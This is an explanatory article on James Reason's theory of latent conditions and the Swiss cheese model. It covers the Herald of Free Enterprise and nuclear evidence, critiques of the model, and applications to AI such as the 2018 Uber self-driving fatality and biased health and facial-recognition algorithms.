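# Latent conditions and resident pathogens: James Reason's accident theory and its application to AI

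## What Reason meant by latent conditions and resident pathogens

A latent condition is a flaw in an organisation's design, management, procedures or resources that exists well before an accident and does no visible harm until something else combines with it. The term comes from James Reason (1938–2025), a British psychologist. He argued that accidents in well-defended systems, such as airliners, nuclear plants and hospitals, start mostly with such flaws, and only in small part with the pilot, operator or nurse who makes the last mistake. He compared the flaws to resident pathogens, which a person can carry for years without falling ill. He made this comparison before he developed his best-known idea, the Swiss cheese model, which pictures safeguards as slices with holes in them.

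### From a teapot to Chernobyl

Reason started a medical degree, switched to psychology after two years, and wrote his thesis on motion sickness and disorientation. Volunteers were scarce because few people wanted to be made sick, according to Flight Safety Australia's *The absent-minded professor who made a safer world* (2025). He found a better subject in the early 1970s, after a slip in his own kitchen. *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's memoir, describes how he was making tea when his cat howled to be fed, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. He noticed afterwards that the slip was not random. Both tasks were habitual, took place in the same familiar room and involved putting something into a container, and the cat had caught his attention just as he was about to spoon in the tea. He began to write down his everyday errors, and his wife and students were soon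 helping, according to *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee and Le Coze's history of his models.

For some years this work remained focused on the psychology of individuals. Reason distinguished slips, in which someone fails to carry out a sound plan as intended, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. A series of disasters followed in the 1980s: the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984; the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion in 1986; and the King's Cross underground fire and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge in 1987.

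Reason described Chernobyl as the turning point in his thinking. The fatal experiment began with a slip that left the reactor running at too low a power, which his scheme could account for. But it could not account for the operators' decision to continue the test in deliberate breach of the operating rules. Attention and memory do not explain a deliberate violation, so Reason had to look at motives, rules and the institutions that write them. The public inquiries into Zeebrugge and King's Cross pointed him the same way, since both concluded that the people on the spot had inherited their troubles from poor design, conflicting goals and bad management. He later described the operators' part as usually "adding the final garnish to a lethal brew" that others have long been cooking, a line Dekker quotes in tribute in *Pure Reason*.

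### Active and latent failures

Reason set out his central distinction in two 1990 texts, the Royal Society paper *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* and the seventh chapter of his book *Human Error*, "Latent errors and systems disasters".

An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for a long time, and become evident only when they combine with local triggers to breach the system's defences. A trigger can be an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. Reason defines a latent failure by its presence "well before the onset of a recognizable accident sequence".

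Active failures generally come from front-line operators: control room staff, ships' crews, train drivers, signalmen, pilots and air traffic controllers. Latent failures mostly come from people removed from the controls in time and space. The Royal Society paper lists designers, high-level decision makers, regulators, managers and maintenance staff, and the *Human Error* chapter adds construction workers.

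A failure is latent when its effect is delayed, regardless of the person's seniority or the kind of mental error involved. Maintenance staff therefore belong on that list, even though they work directly on the equipment and make the same absent-minded slips as anybody else. A part that a fitter forgets to replace on Monday may not matter until the following month.

*Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a page on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, illustrates the difference between active and latent failures with a hospital example. A nurse who programs an intravenous pump wrongly commits an active failure. The hospital's use of several types of pump, which makes such errors more likely, is a latent failure. AHRQ PSNet credits Reason with coining both terms, but Reason referred his readers to earlier work by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and his colleague O. M. Pedersen.

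### The metaphor and its five assumptions

The medical comparison came partly from Reason's two years as a medical student. He pointed out that heart disease and cancer have several causes, and that illness follows when pathogens already in the body combine with outside factors such as stress or toxic agents. Accidents in defended systems likewise result from several factors, each necessary but none sufficient alone. From this comparison Reason drew five general assumptions about how accidents happen.

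1. The likelihood of an accident depends on the total number of pathogens in the system. Every system has some. The more there are, the better the chance that a particular set of them will meet just the triggers needed to complete an accident.

2. Systems that are complex, opaque and tightly coupled hold more pathogens. (In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and nobody can easily pause them or isolate a failed part.) Simpler systems, however, probably need fewer pathogens to fail, because they have fewer defences. It follows that a bare count cannot rank two different systems by risk: a small workshop with three pathogens may be in more danger than a reactor with thirty.

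3. The higher a person stands in an organisation, the more opportunity that person has to create pathogens. A train driver's error affects one train, whereas a board that cuts the maintenance budget affects the whole fleet. Reason also thought that senior people face a standing temptation. Money spent on production brings fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback. Money spent on safety brings feedback that is mostly negative, intermittent and often deceptive, so when the two goals compete in the short term, production tends to win.

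4. Nobody can foresee all the local triggers, though people could and should anticipate some. Pathogens are different. Someone with adequate access and enough knowledge of the system can assess them in advance.

5. Safety specialists would therefore do better to look for pathogens and neutralise them than to try to prevent active failures, which is where most of their effort had gone.

Reason (2000) compared active failures to mosquitoes in *Human error*, a British Medical Journal article that shares its main title with his 1990 book. People can swat them one at a time, but more will come, so it is better to drain the swamp, which represents the latent conditions.

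Reason's argument depends mainly on the claim that pathogens can be assessed, which not everyone fully accepts. Cook, a physician, agrees in the short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain latent failures. But Cook holds that it is difficult to see in advance how any one of them might contribute to an accident, and that the mix keeps changing, partly because of efforts to remove them. The two positions are closer than they look, because an inspector can establish that an alarm is unreliable without knowing which accident it will help cause. But a manager who has found two hundred such flaws may only be able to afford to repair ten. Reason's assumptions give that manager no way to choose, because they cover only the number of pathogens and not how much each one matters.

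### The nuclear evidence

The case for looking for pathogens also depends on what share of accidents they explain. Reason took his evidence on this from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body, had analysed 180 reports of significant events that it received in 1983 and 1984, and had identified 387 root causes. Its analysts attributed 52% of these to human performance problems, 33% to design deficiencies, 7% to manufacturing deficiencies and 3% to external causes, with 5% other or unknown. They also subdivided the human performance problems, and the right-hand column below shows each subdivision as a share of all 387 causes.

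| Human performance problem | Share of the human performance causes | Share of all root causes |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient procedures or documentation | 43% | 22.4% |
| Lack of knowledge or training | 18% | 9.4% |
| Failure to follow procedures | 16% | 8.3% |
| Deficient planning or scheduling | 10% | 5.2% |
| Miscommunication | 6% | 3.1% |
| Deficient supervision | 3% | 1.6% |
| Policy problems | 2% | 1.0% |
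| Other | 2% | 1.0% |

Reason concluded that at least 92% of the root causes were man-made, counting human performance, design and manufacturing together. He also concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total, and that most of the rest began in maintenance work or in decisions by managers.

He did not show how he arrived at 8%. The only line in the breakdown that matches is failure to follow procedures, since 16% of 52% is 8.3%, or about 32 of the 387 causes. If he used that line, the figure depends heavily on how the analysts sorted the causes. Some of the people who failed to follow procedures may have been maintenance workers, which would make the operators' share even lower. But an operator who misjudged the state of the plant because of inadequate training would probably be counted under lack of knowledge, and one who misheard an instruction under miscommunication.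 If everything in those two categories were attributed to operators, their share would rise to about 21%.

The operators' share also depends on whether one counts causes or events. The analysts found a little over two root causes per event, so the 32 operator causes, 8% of all the root causes, could have contributed to as many as 32 of the 180 events, or 18%.

The direction of the finding is more reliable than the number. Deficient procedures and deficient designs together make up about 55% of all the causes, and no plausible re-sorting would make operators the main source. But a heading like "deficient procedures" places the cause with the person who wrote the manual rather than the person who acted, so an analysis using such headings was bound to find many causes upstream. The headings also don't include maintenance. Reason had firmer support for that part of his claim in two other studies,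 which found that omissions of necessary steps were the largest single category of human problem in nuclear plant operations.

The reports are not a test of his first assumption, that more pathogens make accidents more likely, because they cover only plants and periods in which something went wrong. To test it, somebody would also have to count the poor procedures in plants that had no events and compare the two groups.

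### From latent failure to latent condition

Reason used the term "latent errors" in his 1990 book and "latent failures" in his paper of the same year. By his 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, he had settled on "latent conditions". Larouzee and Le Coze trace the change to John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who met Reason at a conference in 1981 and became a long-term collaborator. Wreathall argued that a decision can create a weakness in a system without being an error.

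Suppose a hospital's usual supplier runs short of infusion pumps, and the hospital buys a second make so as not to turn patients away. The decision is sensible, and perhaps the only decent one, but it leaves the wards with two kinds of pump, and sooner or later a tired nurse will enter a dose on one as if it were the other. The term "latent condition" describes the state of the wards without implying, as "latent failure" does, that the buyer did something wrong.

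Reason changed the idea as well as the term. In the Royal Society paper he had assumed that latent failures originate mainly in the errors of senior decision makers. By 2000 he was writing that the decisions behind latent conditions "may be mistaken, but they need not be", and that all strategic decisions of this sort can introduce pathogens. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, quotes a correspondingly broad range of examples from the 1997 book: poor design, gaps in supervision, undetected manufacturing defects, unworkable procedures, clumsy automation, shortfalls in training, and inadequate tools. The later view is fairer to managers and, as the pump example suggests, more accurate about how weaknesses arise. But if any strategic decision can introduce a pathogen, an investigator who looks for one behind an accident will nearly always find it, and it becomes harder to say what would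 count as a system with few pathogens.

### Turner, Perrow and an admission

Others before Reason had looked for the origins of disaster long before the event. The British sociologist Barry Turner described a long incubation period before a disaster, in which warning signs build up and people miss or misread them. According to Choo, Turner based this on 84 official British accident reports covering eleven years. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex and so tightly coupled that unexpected interactions between failures are inevitable, and he called the result a normal accident. In *Normal accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) writes that "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He uses "normal" to describe the system, not the frequency of accidents.

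Reason's Royal Society paper cites Perrow for the assumption that complex, tightly coupled systems hold more pathogens. Turner's influence is less certain, since the paper does not cite him. Larouzee and Le Coze say only that Reason may have turned Turner's incubation period into the resident pathogen, though Reason did know Turner's collaborator Nick Pidgeon at the time.

Reason differed from both Turner and Perrow. Turner was concerned with information that people had but failed to use, whereas a resident pathogen may give no warning sign. Perrow was more pessimistic than Reason about remedies. He drew on a nuclear safety editor's argument that adding backup components also adds complexity, and with it new ways to fail. Reason shared some of that worry. He wrote that layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who run it, but he thought a determined organisation could find its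 pathogens and deal with them.

Reason wrote in 1990 that the resident pathogen metaphor was "far from being a workable theory" and that its terms were "still unacceptably vague". He compared it with accident proneness, the largely discredited idea that certain people are by nature liable to have accidents. That theory collapsed when researchers found that the group of people with many accidents kept changing, and that nobody could identify an accident-prone personality. He warned that the idea of resident pathogens would fail too if investigators could recognise them only after an accident. He wanted a general measure, like a white cell count or a blood pressure reading, that would show how sick an organisation was while everything still seemed to be working, but he did not have one at the time.

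## How latent conditions combine with errors to cause an accident

The resident pathogen metaphor does not explain how a boardroom decision can lead to a ferry capsizing. To explain this, Reason began with healthy organisations and asked what any system needs to produce something, whether electricity, chemicals or sea crossings. In discussions with Wreathall, he arrived at five elements: decision makers, line management, preconditions, productive activities and defences. The effects of a bad decision pass through these in order and take a different form at each.

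### The five elements of production

Decision makers, meaning the people who design a system and the senior executives who run it, set its goals and allocate money, equipment, people and time. Reason assumed that even in the best-run organisations some of their important decisions will prove mistaken, so he focused less on preventing such decisions than on detecting and correcting their effects. Executives often miss these effects because they have a comfortable explanation for a bad safety record. They can blame careless operators and point to the safety devices they have already installed, so their next decision is no better informed than the last.

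Line managers run the specialist departments that carry out the strategy. A single decision, such as to cut costs, can cause different problems in different departments. In operations, it may lead to too few staff or a poor schedule; in training, to people who don't know the rules; in maintenance, to shoddy work; and in purchasing, to defective equipment.

Preconditions are the state of the equipment and the workforce as they start the job. The machines should be reliable and the people skilled, alert and motivated. Failures higher in the organization instead produce what Reason calls psychological precursors, such as time pressure, a heavy workload or ignorance of how the system works. One department's failings can produce several of these precursors. The same precursor can also come from different departments, so an investigator who finds a hurried crew does not yet know whether to look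 at scheduling, procedures, training or maintenance.

Productive activities are the work itself, where the precursors lead to unsafe acts. Reason thought most of these acts were unpredictable, because one precursor can provoke an almost unlimited variety of them, some quite bizarre.

Defences are the safeguards between an unsafe act and its consequences. They usually work, and very few unsafe acts do any damage. An accident needs what Reason called a "trajectory of opportunity" through all the defences, which opens only when several causes combine. Some of those causes are latent, and others are local, such as the unusual cold on the night before the Challenger launch. Operators also sometimes remove defences for reasons that seem sensible at the time. The test plan at Chernobyl required the emergency core cooling system to be off, and the operators later disabled the remaining defences as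 they improvised with an increasingly unstable reactor.

Reason added that not all pathogens start at the top, because people at every level bring to work their own capacity for error, stress and ignorance.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized. A British government page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. The formal investigation under Mr Justice Sheen had confirmed 188 deaths when it reported in September 1987. Reason's paper covers the accident in a few lines, but Sheen's findings make it possible to trace the accident through all five elements.

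The company's senior managers put strong pressure on crews to meet a tight schedule for docking at Dover. Management had also turned down its captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were shut. These priorities left the ships with too few crew. They also led to orders under which the loading officer was responsible for seeing the doors secured but was also expected on the bridge for departure. The crew were overworked and in a hurry, and it was their custom to assume that all was well unless somebody reported otherwise.

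The unsafe acts followed from these conditions. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer left the car deck believing he had seen the assistant bosun on his way to close them. The captain heard no report that the doors were open and took the ship to sea. Few defences remained. He could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator light to show whether they were closed, and the car deck had no bulkheads to hold back the water.

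The ship was also floating nose-down, which brought the open doorway closer to the sea. Reason lists this trim among the local triggers and blames it on an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities. The tide was a local trigger, but the docking facilities were unsuitable for the ship on other days too, so they seem more like a latent condition. The open doors could not have sunk the ship on their own. A sister ship had sailed with its doors open in 1983 and come to no harm.

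### Types and tokens

Reason also adopted a distinction between failure types and failure tokens from Patrick Hudson of the University of Leiden, who first applied it to accidents. A type is a general deficiency, and a token is a particular flaw or act that it produces. For example, overwork on the company's ferries was a type, which produced the token of one seaman being asleep at the wrong moment.

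The same thing can be a token at one level and a type at the next. For example, time pressure in a particular crew may be a token of poor scheduling, and it is also a type that produces tokens, which are the things the crew does wrong in its haste.

The distinction matters for prevention because correcting a type can remove a whole class of tokens, including those nobody has thought of. Reason used the word "tokenism" for concentrating instead on preventing a repeat of the particular act that caused the last accident. A ferry company could discipline every seaman who overslept and still lose a ship to some other lapse by a tired crew. Reason made an exception for unsafe acts that recur in a recognisable form, such as failing to wear protective equipment, which a targeted programme can reduce. He also accepted that some unsafe acts will happen whatever anyone does about the types, so every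 hazardous system needs defences.

### Two effects of a latent condition

In his 2000 article, Reason reduced this long chain to two effects. Latent conditions provoke errors in the workplace through understaffing, fatigue, time pressure, inexperience or inadequate equipment. They also leave lasting holes in the defences, such as distrusted alarms, unworkable procedures and design or construction faults. On the Herald, overwork increased the chance that somebody would fail to close the doors, and the captain was less likely to find out because of the missing light.

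A latent condition that directly weakens a defence can contribute to an accident even if no front-line worker makes an error. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason came to this view after studying many accident reports, including the Challenger report. In 1993 he added a separate path to his diagram that ran directly from management decisions to the defences. He later wrote that unsafe acts by front-line staff were "not essential – though common".

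### How the cheese arrived

The Swiss cheese picture took thirteen years to reach its familiar form. In 1987 Reason was struggling with the manuscript of *Human Error*. One evening, while Wreathall was staying with him, the two sketched a model on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. The planes reflected Wreathall's background in nuclear engineering, where designers practise defence in depth by placing several barriers between a fault and a catastrophe. In the versions Reason published in 1990, the planes stood for the five elements of production.

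One of those versions had circular holes, which reminded Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, of Swiss cheese. He suggested the comparison in the early 1990s. Hopkins (2023) points out in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* that Reason's 1997 book contained both an elaborate diagram and a simplified one that already resembled slices of cheese. The comparison became famous with Reason's 2000 article in the British Medical Journal, where he simplified his model for doctors, who knew less about this kind of research than people in aviation or nuclear power.

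The simplification removed much of the theory. In 1990 the slices represented different parts of an organisation, and unsafe acts had their own slice. In the 2000 picture every slice is a defence, and a hole may be either an active failure or a latent condition, with nothing to distinguish them. The picture also omits the arrows that showed where the holes came from, and it gives no sign that the holes move, although Reason's text describes them as continually opening, shutting and shifting. Most importantly, it does not show that one decision may have made holes in several slices at once.

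### Why a shared weakness matters so much

A calculation with illustrative numbers, which are not Reason's own, shows how serious that last omission is. Suppose a system has four defences, each fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the others more likely. The chance that all four fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose the four defences share a weakness, such as a shortage of staff, which is present with probability 0.01 and always defeats all four. The chance that all four fail becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0101, which is roughly a hundred times the 0.0001 chance without the shared weakness. Engineers call the simultaneous failure of several defences through one underlying weakness a common-cause failure.

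| Arrangement | Chance that every defence fails |
|---|---|
| Four independent defences | 1 in 10,000 |
| Four defences with a shared weakness | about 1 in 99 |
| Five defences, all with the shared weakness | about 1 in 100 |
| Five defences, with the fifth free of the shared weakness | about 1 in 990 |

Adding a fifth defence of the same kind barely reduces the risk, but adding one that the weakness cannot affect, or making the weakness ten times rarer, would cut it about tenfold. Testing the defences one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because each would fail 10.9% of the time instead of 10%.

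The Herald had a weakness of this sort. Three men were supposed to keep the ship from sailing with its doors open: a crewman to close them, an officer to check them and another officer to give the order to sail. But all three worked to the same schedule, and neither officer had positive confirmation that the doors were shut.

### Dominoes and independent barriers

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in 2011 that Reason's model assumes independent barriers and some randomness in whether the holes line up. The assumption of independence was one of her main complaints. She also called the model "simply another version of Heinrich's Domino Model with different terminology".

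Leveson was referring to H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931. Heinrich pictured an injury as the last of five dominoes in a row, where the fall of the first brings down the rest. In order, the dominoes are the worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury.

Hopkins, an Australian safety researcher, rightly rejects the comparison with dominoes because the two models use different ideas of cause. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, each failed defence is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, and the failure of one does not cause the next to fail. If the first defence fails, Reason expects the second to hold.

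His answer on independence is less convincing. Hopkins admits in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, and that sometimes the collapse of one causes the rest to collapse, as dominoes do. He adds that this is "not the fault of the model". Reason's theory does allow for shared weaknesses, because the path he drew in 1993 from management to the defences lets one decision weaken several of them. Hopkins also argues that major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, possibly for a small number of organisational reasons. But the 2000 picture shows separate slices with scattered holes, and a reader who knows only that picture will naturally multiply the probabilities, so Leveson's objection is fair as a criticism of the picture. None of Reason's diagrams gives a way to estimate how much weakness the defences share, and that estimate matters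 most in the example above.

### Linear and static

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, sorts accident models into three families. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (Bracco and Ivaldi, 2023) illustrates each with an example. Simple linear models, such as Heinrich's dominoes, explain an accident as a chain of events. Complex linear models, among which Hollnagel includes the Swiss cheese model, explain it as dangerous conditions and unsafe acts that line up along a path. In non-linear models, an accident can emerge from the way many factors interact. Sidney Dekker, who paid tribute to Reason in *Pure Reason*, argues that viewing an organisation as a static set of separable parts encourages safety staff to check the quality of each part and neglect the whole.

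A warning light on the Herald's bridge would have been an extra defence, or another slice of cheese in Reason's picture. But a captain who came to rely on it might have stopped asking the deck crew about the doors, and the crew, no longer expecting the question, might have checked them less carefully. The light would then have weakened two existing defences. Reason's picture cannot show this effect because its slices are fixed.

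Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics have attacked only the 2000 picture and ignored earlier ones, including a 1995 version with double-headed arrows for feedback between the parts of an organisation. They also consider the model systemic because it covers the whole organisation, including senior managers. The 1995 version is the better evidence, though not strong, because Reason soon dropped it and Larouzee and Le Coze know of nobody who has used it since. Including senior managers does not answer Hollnagel, because a model can cover every level of a company and still have causes running in only one direction. *Hot cheese*, a later revision of the model, acknowledges that critics have found Reason's picture too simple and static, and tries to portray the layers of defence more realistically.

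Dekker also objects to working backwards from accidents. He argues that the past does not fully determine the future, and he warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Hopkins answers that investigators need to find conditions that somebody could have changed to prevent the accident, which does not require predicting the future. He accepts that hindsight distorts judgements of blame, but thinks it is an advantage when the aim is prevention, because it reveals things the people involved could not see.

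That argument is a good defence of accident investigation, but it gives less support to Reason's larger claim that people can find latent conditions before an accident. An investigator who knows the outcome may easily overestimate how visible the flaw was beforehand.

### Too vague to use

Other critics accept the theory but find the model too general to apply. It does not explain how to decide what counts as a slice or a hole in a real hospital or airline, so users have to decide for themselves. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested whether users understood the picture the same way.

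Perneger, a researcher at Geneva's university hospitals, surveyed people at a healthcare quality conference and on the internet about Reason's Swiss cheese model. He analysed the answers of the 85 who said they were quite or very familiar with it. They saw Reason's 2000 picture of the model without its labels and ticked the statements they thought matched it. On average they gave 15.3 correct answers out of 23, compared with the 11.5 Perneger expected from guessing.

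That score flatters them. Leaving a wrong statement unticked counted as a correct answer, and 12 of the 23 statements were wrong, so a person who ticked nothing at all would have scored 12. The individual answers tell more:

| Statement that fits the model | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients | 72% |
| A hole is a weakness in the defences | 64% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to harm | 48% |
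| A hole can be a latent error | 33% |
| An active error appears as one of the holes | 31% |
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | 89% |
| Adding a slice makes the system safer | 32% |

Most respondents understood that defences have weaknesses. Far fewer saw that the holes represent both active and latent errors, which is the part of the picture that expresses Reason's theory. The respondents had volunteered, and nobody had validated the questionnaire, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Removing the labels also made the task harder than it would be in a lecture. Even so, about nine in ten respondents called the model quite or very useful, and those who said they knew it very well did no better than the rest.

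Larouzee and Le Coze think this looseness contributed to the model's success, because it lets engineers, managers and regulators discuss an accident using the same drawing. They quote the French writer Paul Valéry, who said that everything simple is false and everything else is unusable. This is a reasonable defence of a teaching aid, but it is less helpful to an investigator who has to decide how far back to look for causes. Reason himself worried about this, writing in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place. Others have since warned that investigations based on his model can become a witch-hunt for latent offenders when ordinary human error was the main cause.

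Larouzee and Le Coze also suggest that some critics had rival methods to sell. They note that Reason had commercial interests too, since he and Wreathall founded a consulting company in the early 1990s. These interests are not evidence about whether barriers fail independently.

Reason himself conceded in 2006 that no "crucial experiment" could lead anyone to reject the Swiss cheese model, and wrote that he had never meant it as a scientific model at that level. An investigator can describe any accident afterwards as a set of holes that lined up. But the concession does not cover all of Reason's claims. In 1990 he had wanted researchers to find a measure of an organisation's safety, comparable to a blood pressure reading, and show that organisations with worse readings have more accidents across many kinds of system. Finding no such connection would count against the theory.

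## How latent conditions arise in AI development and deployment

Reason developed his theory from accidents involving ferries, reactors and railways, but at least one accident involving AI has had a comparably detailed public investigation. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, investigated for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last ten seconds before the collision from the car's data.

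### The active failure in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. One employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but a television show was streaming on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her last glance down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

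The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's failings, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Reason's theory puts more weight on why the operator was likely to stop watching and why nothing else stopped the car.

### What the software did with the pedestrian

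The car's radar detected the woman when she was still about 350 feet away. The software then kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
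| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. So although the sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds as she crossed the road, the software never combined her positions into a path. It also couldn't assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a marked crossing. It could infer such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

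Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Whenever hard braking seemed necessary, the software waited, without alerting the operator, to check whether the danger was real and whether the operator would take over. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

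The pause probably mattered less than the lost tracking history. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had started to brake at once, within that limit, it would still have reached the woman at 30 mph or more. When Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, the car recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. Uber was testing its own product, but the result fits the timeline.

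### The conditions behind the crash

The Volvo came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a real car at a moving dummy with a bicycle, the car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply.

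Uber switched the system off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Wreathall had this kind of decision in mind when he objected to the word "failure", since it was defensible on engineering grounds but still a source of weakness. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed a priority rule with Volvo, and both systems were running together within nine months.

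In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. A new tablet made logging simpler, and one-person crews let the company run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague beside her to object if she used her phone.

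Uber could have checked on her, because every car had a camera facing the driver's seat. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed hers. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

Arizona required very little of companies testing self-driving cars. An executive order that the governor signed 17 days before the crash required a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it didn't have to submit anything. Switching off the Volvo's emergency braking also didn't violate any federal standard, because none required cars to have it.

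The engineers who held back the brakes and those who switched off Volvo's system all relied on the operator to catch whatever their decisions let through, and Arizona treated her presence as reason enough not to look further. Several apparent defences had been reduced to one person with a dull job. The NTSB reviewed research on how people supervise automation and found consistent evidence that they do it very poorly, and that they get worse as the automation fails less often. The same conditions therefore removed the other defences and made the active failure more likely, which are the two effects Reason described in 2000.

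The case offers unusually good evidence for Reason's view that latent conditions can be seen before an accident. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to prepare them for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, and operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. Someone at Uber therefore knew about the hazard that the software could not handle. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company also caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, although it hardly checked. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, which dealt with the individual violations (Reason's "tokens") but not the underlying organisational problem (the "type").

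The accident record, however, contained almost no warning. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that "the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place". That is almost exactly Reason's view of pathogens and triggers, though Landsberg was writing with hindsight.

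### A Swiss cheese analysis of the same crash

Appicharla (2026) applies Reason's theory directly in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, a desk study published by the International Council on Systems Engineering. The study combines the Swiss cheese model with a fault tree for finding management failings. It lists inadequate barriers at every level, from federal policy and vehicle standards, through Arizona's oversight and Uber's engineering processes, to the training of operators and road users.

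Much of that list repeats the official findings, but Appicharla's criticism of what the investigators left out is a useful addition. They recorded that the labels kept changing but, according to Appicharla, did not examine the machine-learning software that produced them or ask whether its training data lacked scenes like this one. If such scenes were missing, that was a latent condition earlier in the causal chain than any in the official account. Appicharla also cites a warning that automatic emergency braking could mask failures of the machine-learning software. Developers have less reason to investigate those failures when the braking keeps preventing crashes.

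Other parts of the study are weaker. It attributes failings at almost every level to psychological biases, such as anchoring or omission bias, without evidence of what the people involved were thinking. It also counts the pedestrian's crossing as an active failure. Although she broke Arizona law, and a high level of methamphetamine in her blood may have impaired her judgement, she was not operating the system. Her crossing is better described as a local trigger, which Uber could have expected because people cross roads in the wrong place every day.

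### Other stages of the AI life cycle

In Tempe, the problems arose in design and road testing. Latent conditions can also enter earlier, when developers decide what a system should predict. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019. A health-care algorithm selected patients for extra care, and its developers used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. In the United States, far less is spent on care for Black patients than for white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy had introduced it.

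The case fits Reason's idea in that the flaw came from an early, reasonable-looking decision by people far from any clinic. But a resident pathogen lies dormant until something triggers it, whereas this flaw presumably did harm from the first day of use. Nobody noticed because the harm was spread over many patients and looked like routine administration.

The next stage is training. Appicharla's question about Uber's data remains open, and the best evidence for this stage comes from the deliberate experiment described below. The 2018 study *Gender Shades* provides a clearer example for evaluation. It found that three major facial-recognition systems performed far worse on women of colour. Kroll and colleagues infer that the developers had not tested on a representative range of people. Such a gap in a test set is a latent condition in a defence, because it lets a faulty system pass.

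The weakness that researchers describe most often at release is that companies judge themselves. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the leading AI companies define, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain their own releases. They compare this with Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on the US regulator's behalf before two of the aircraft crashed.

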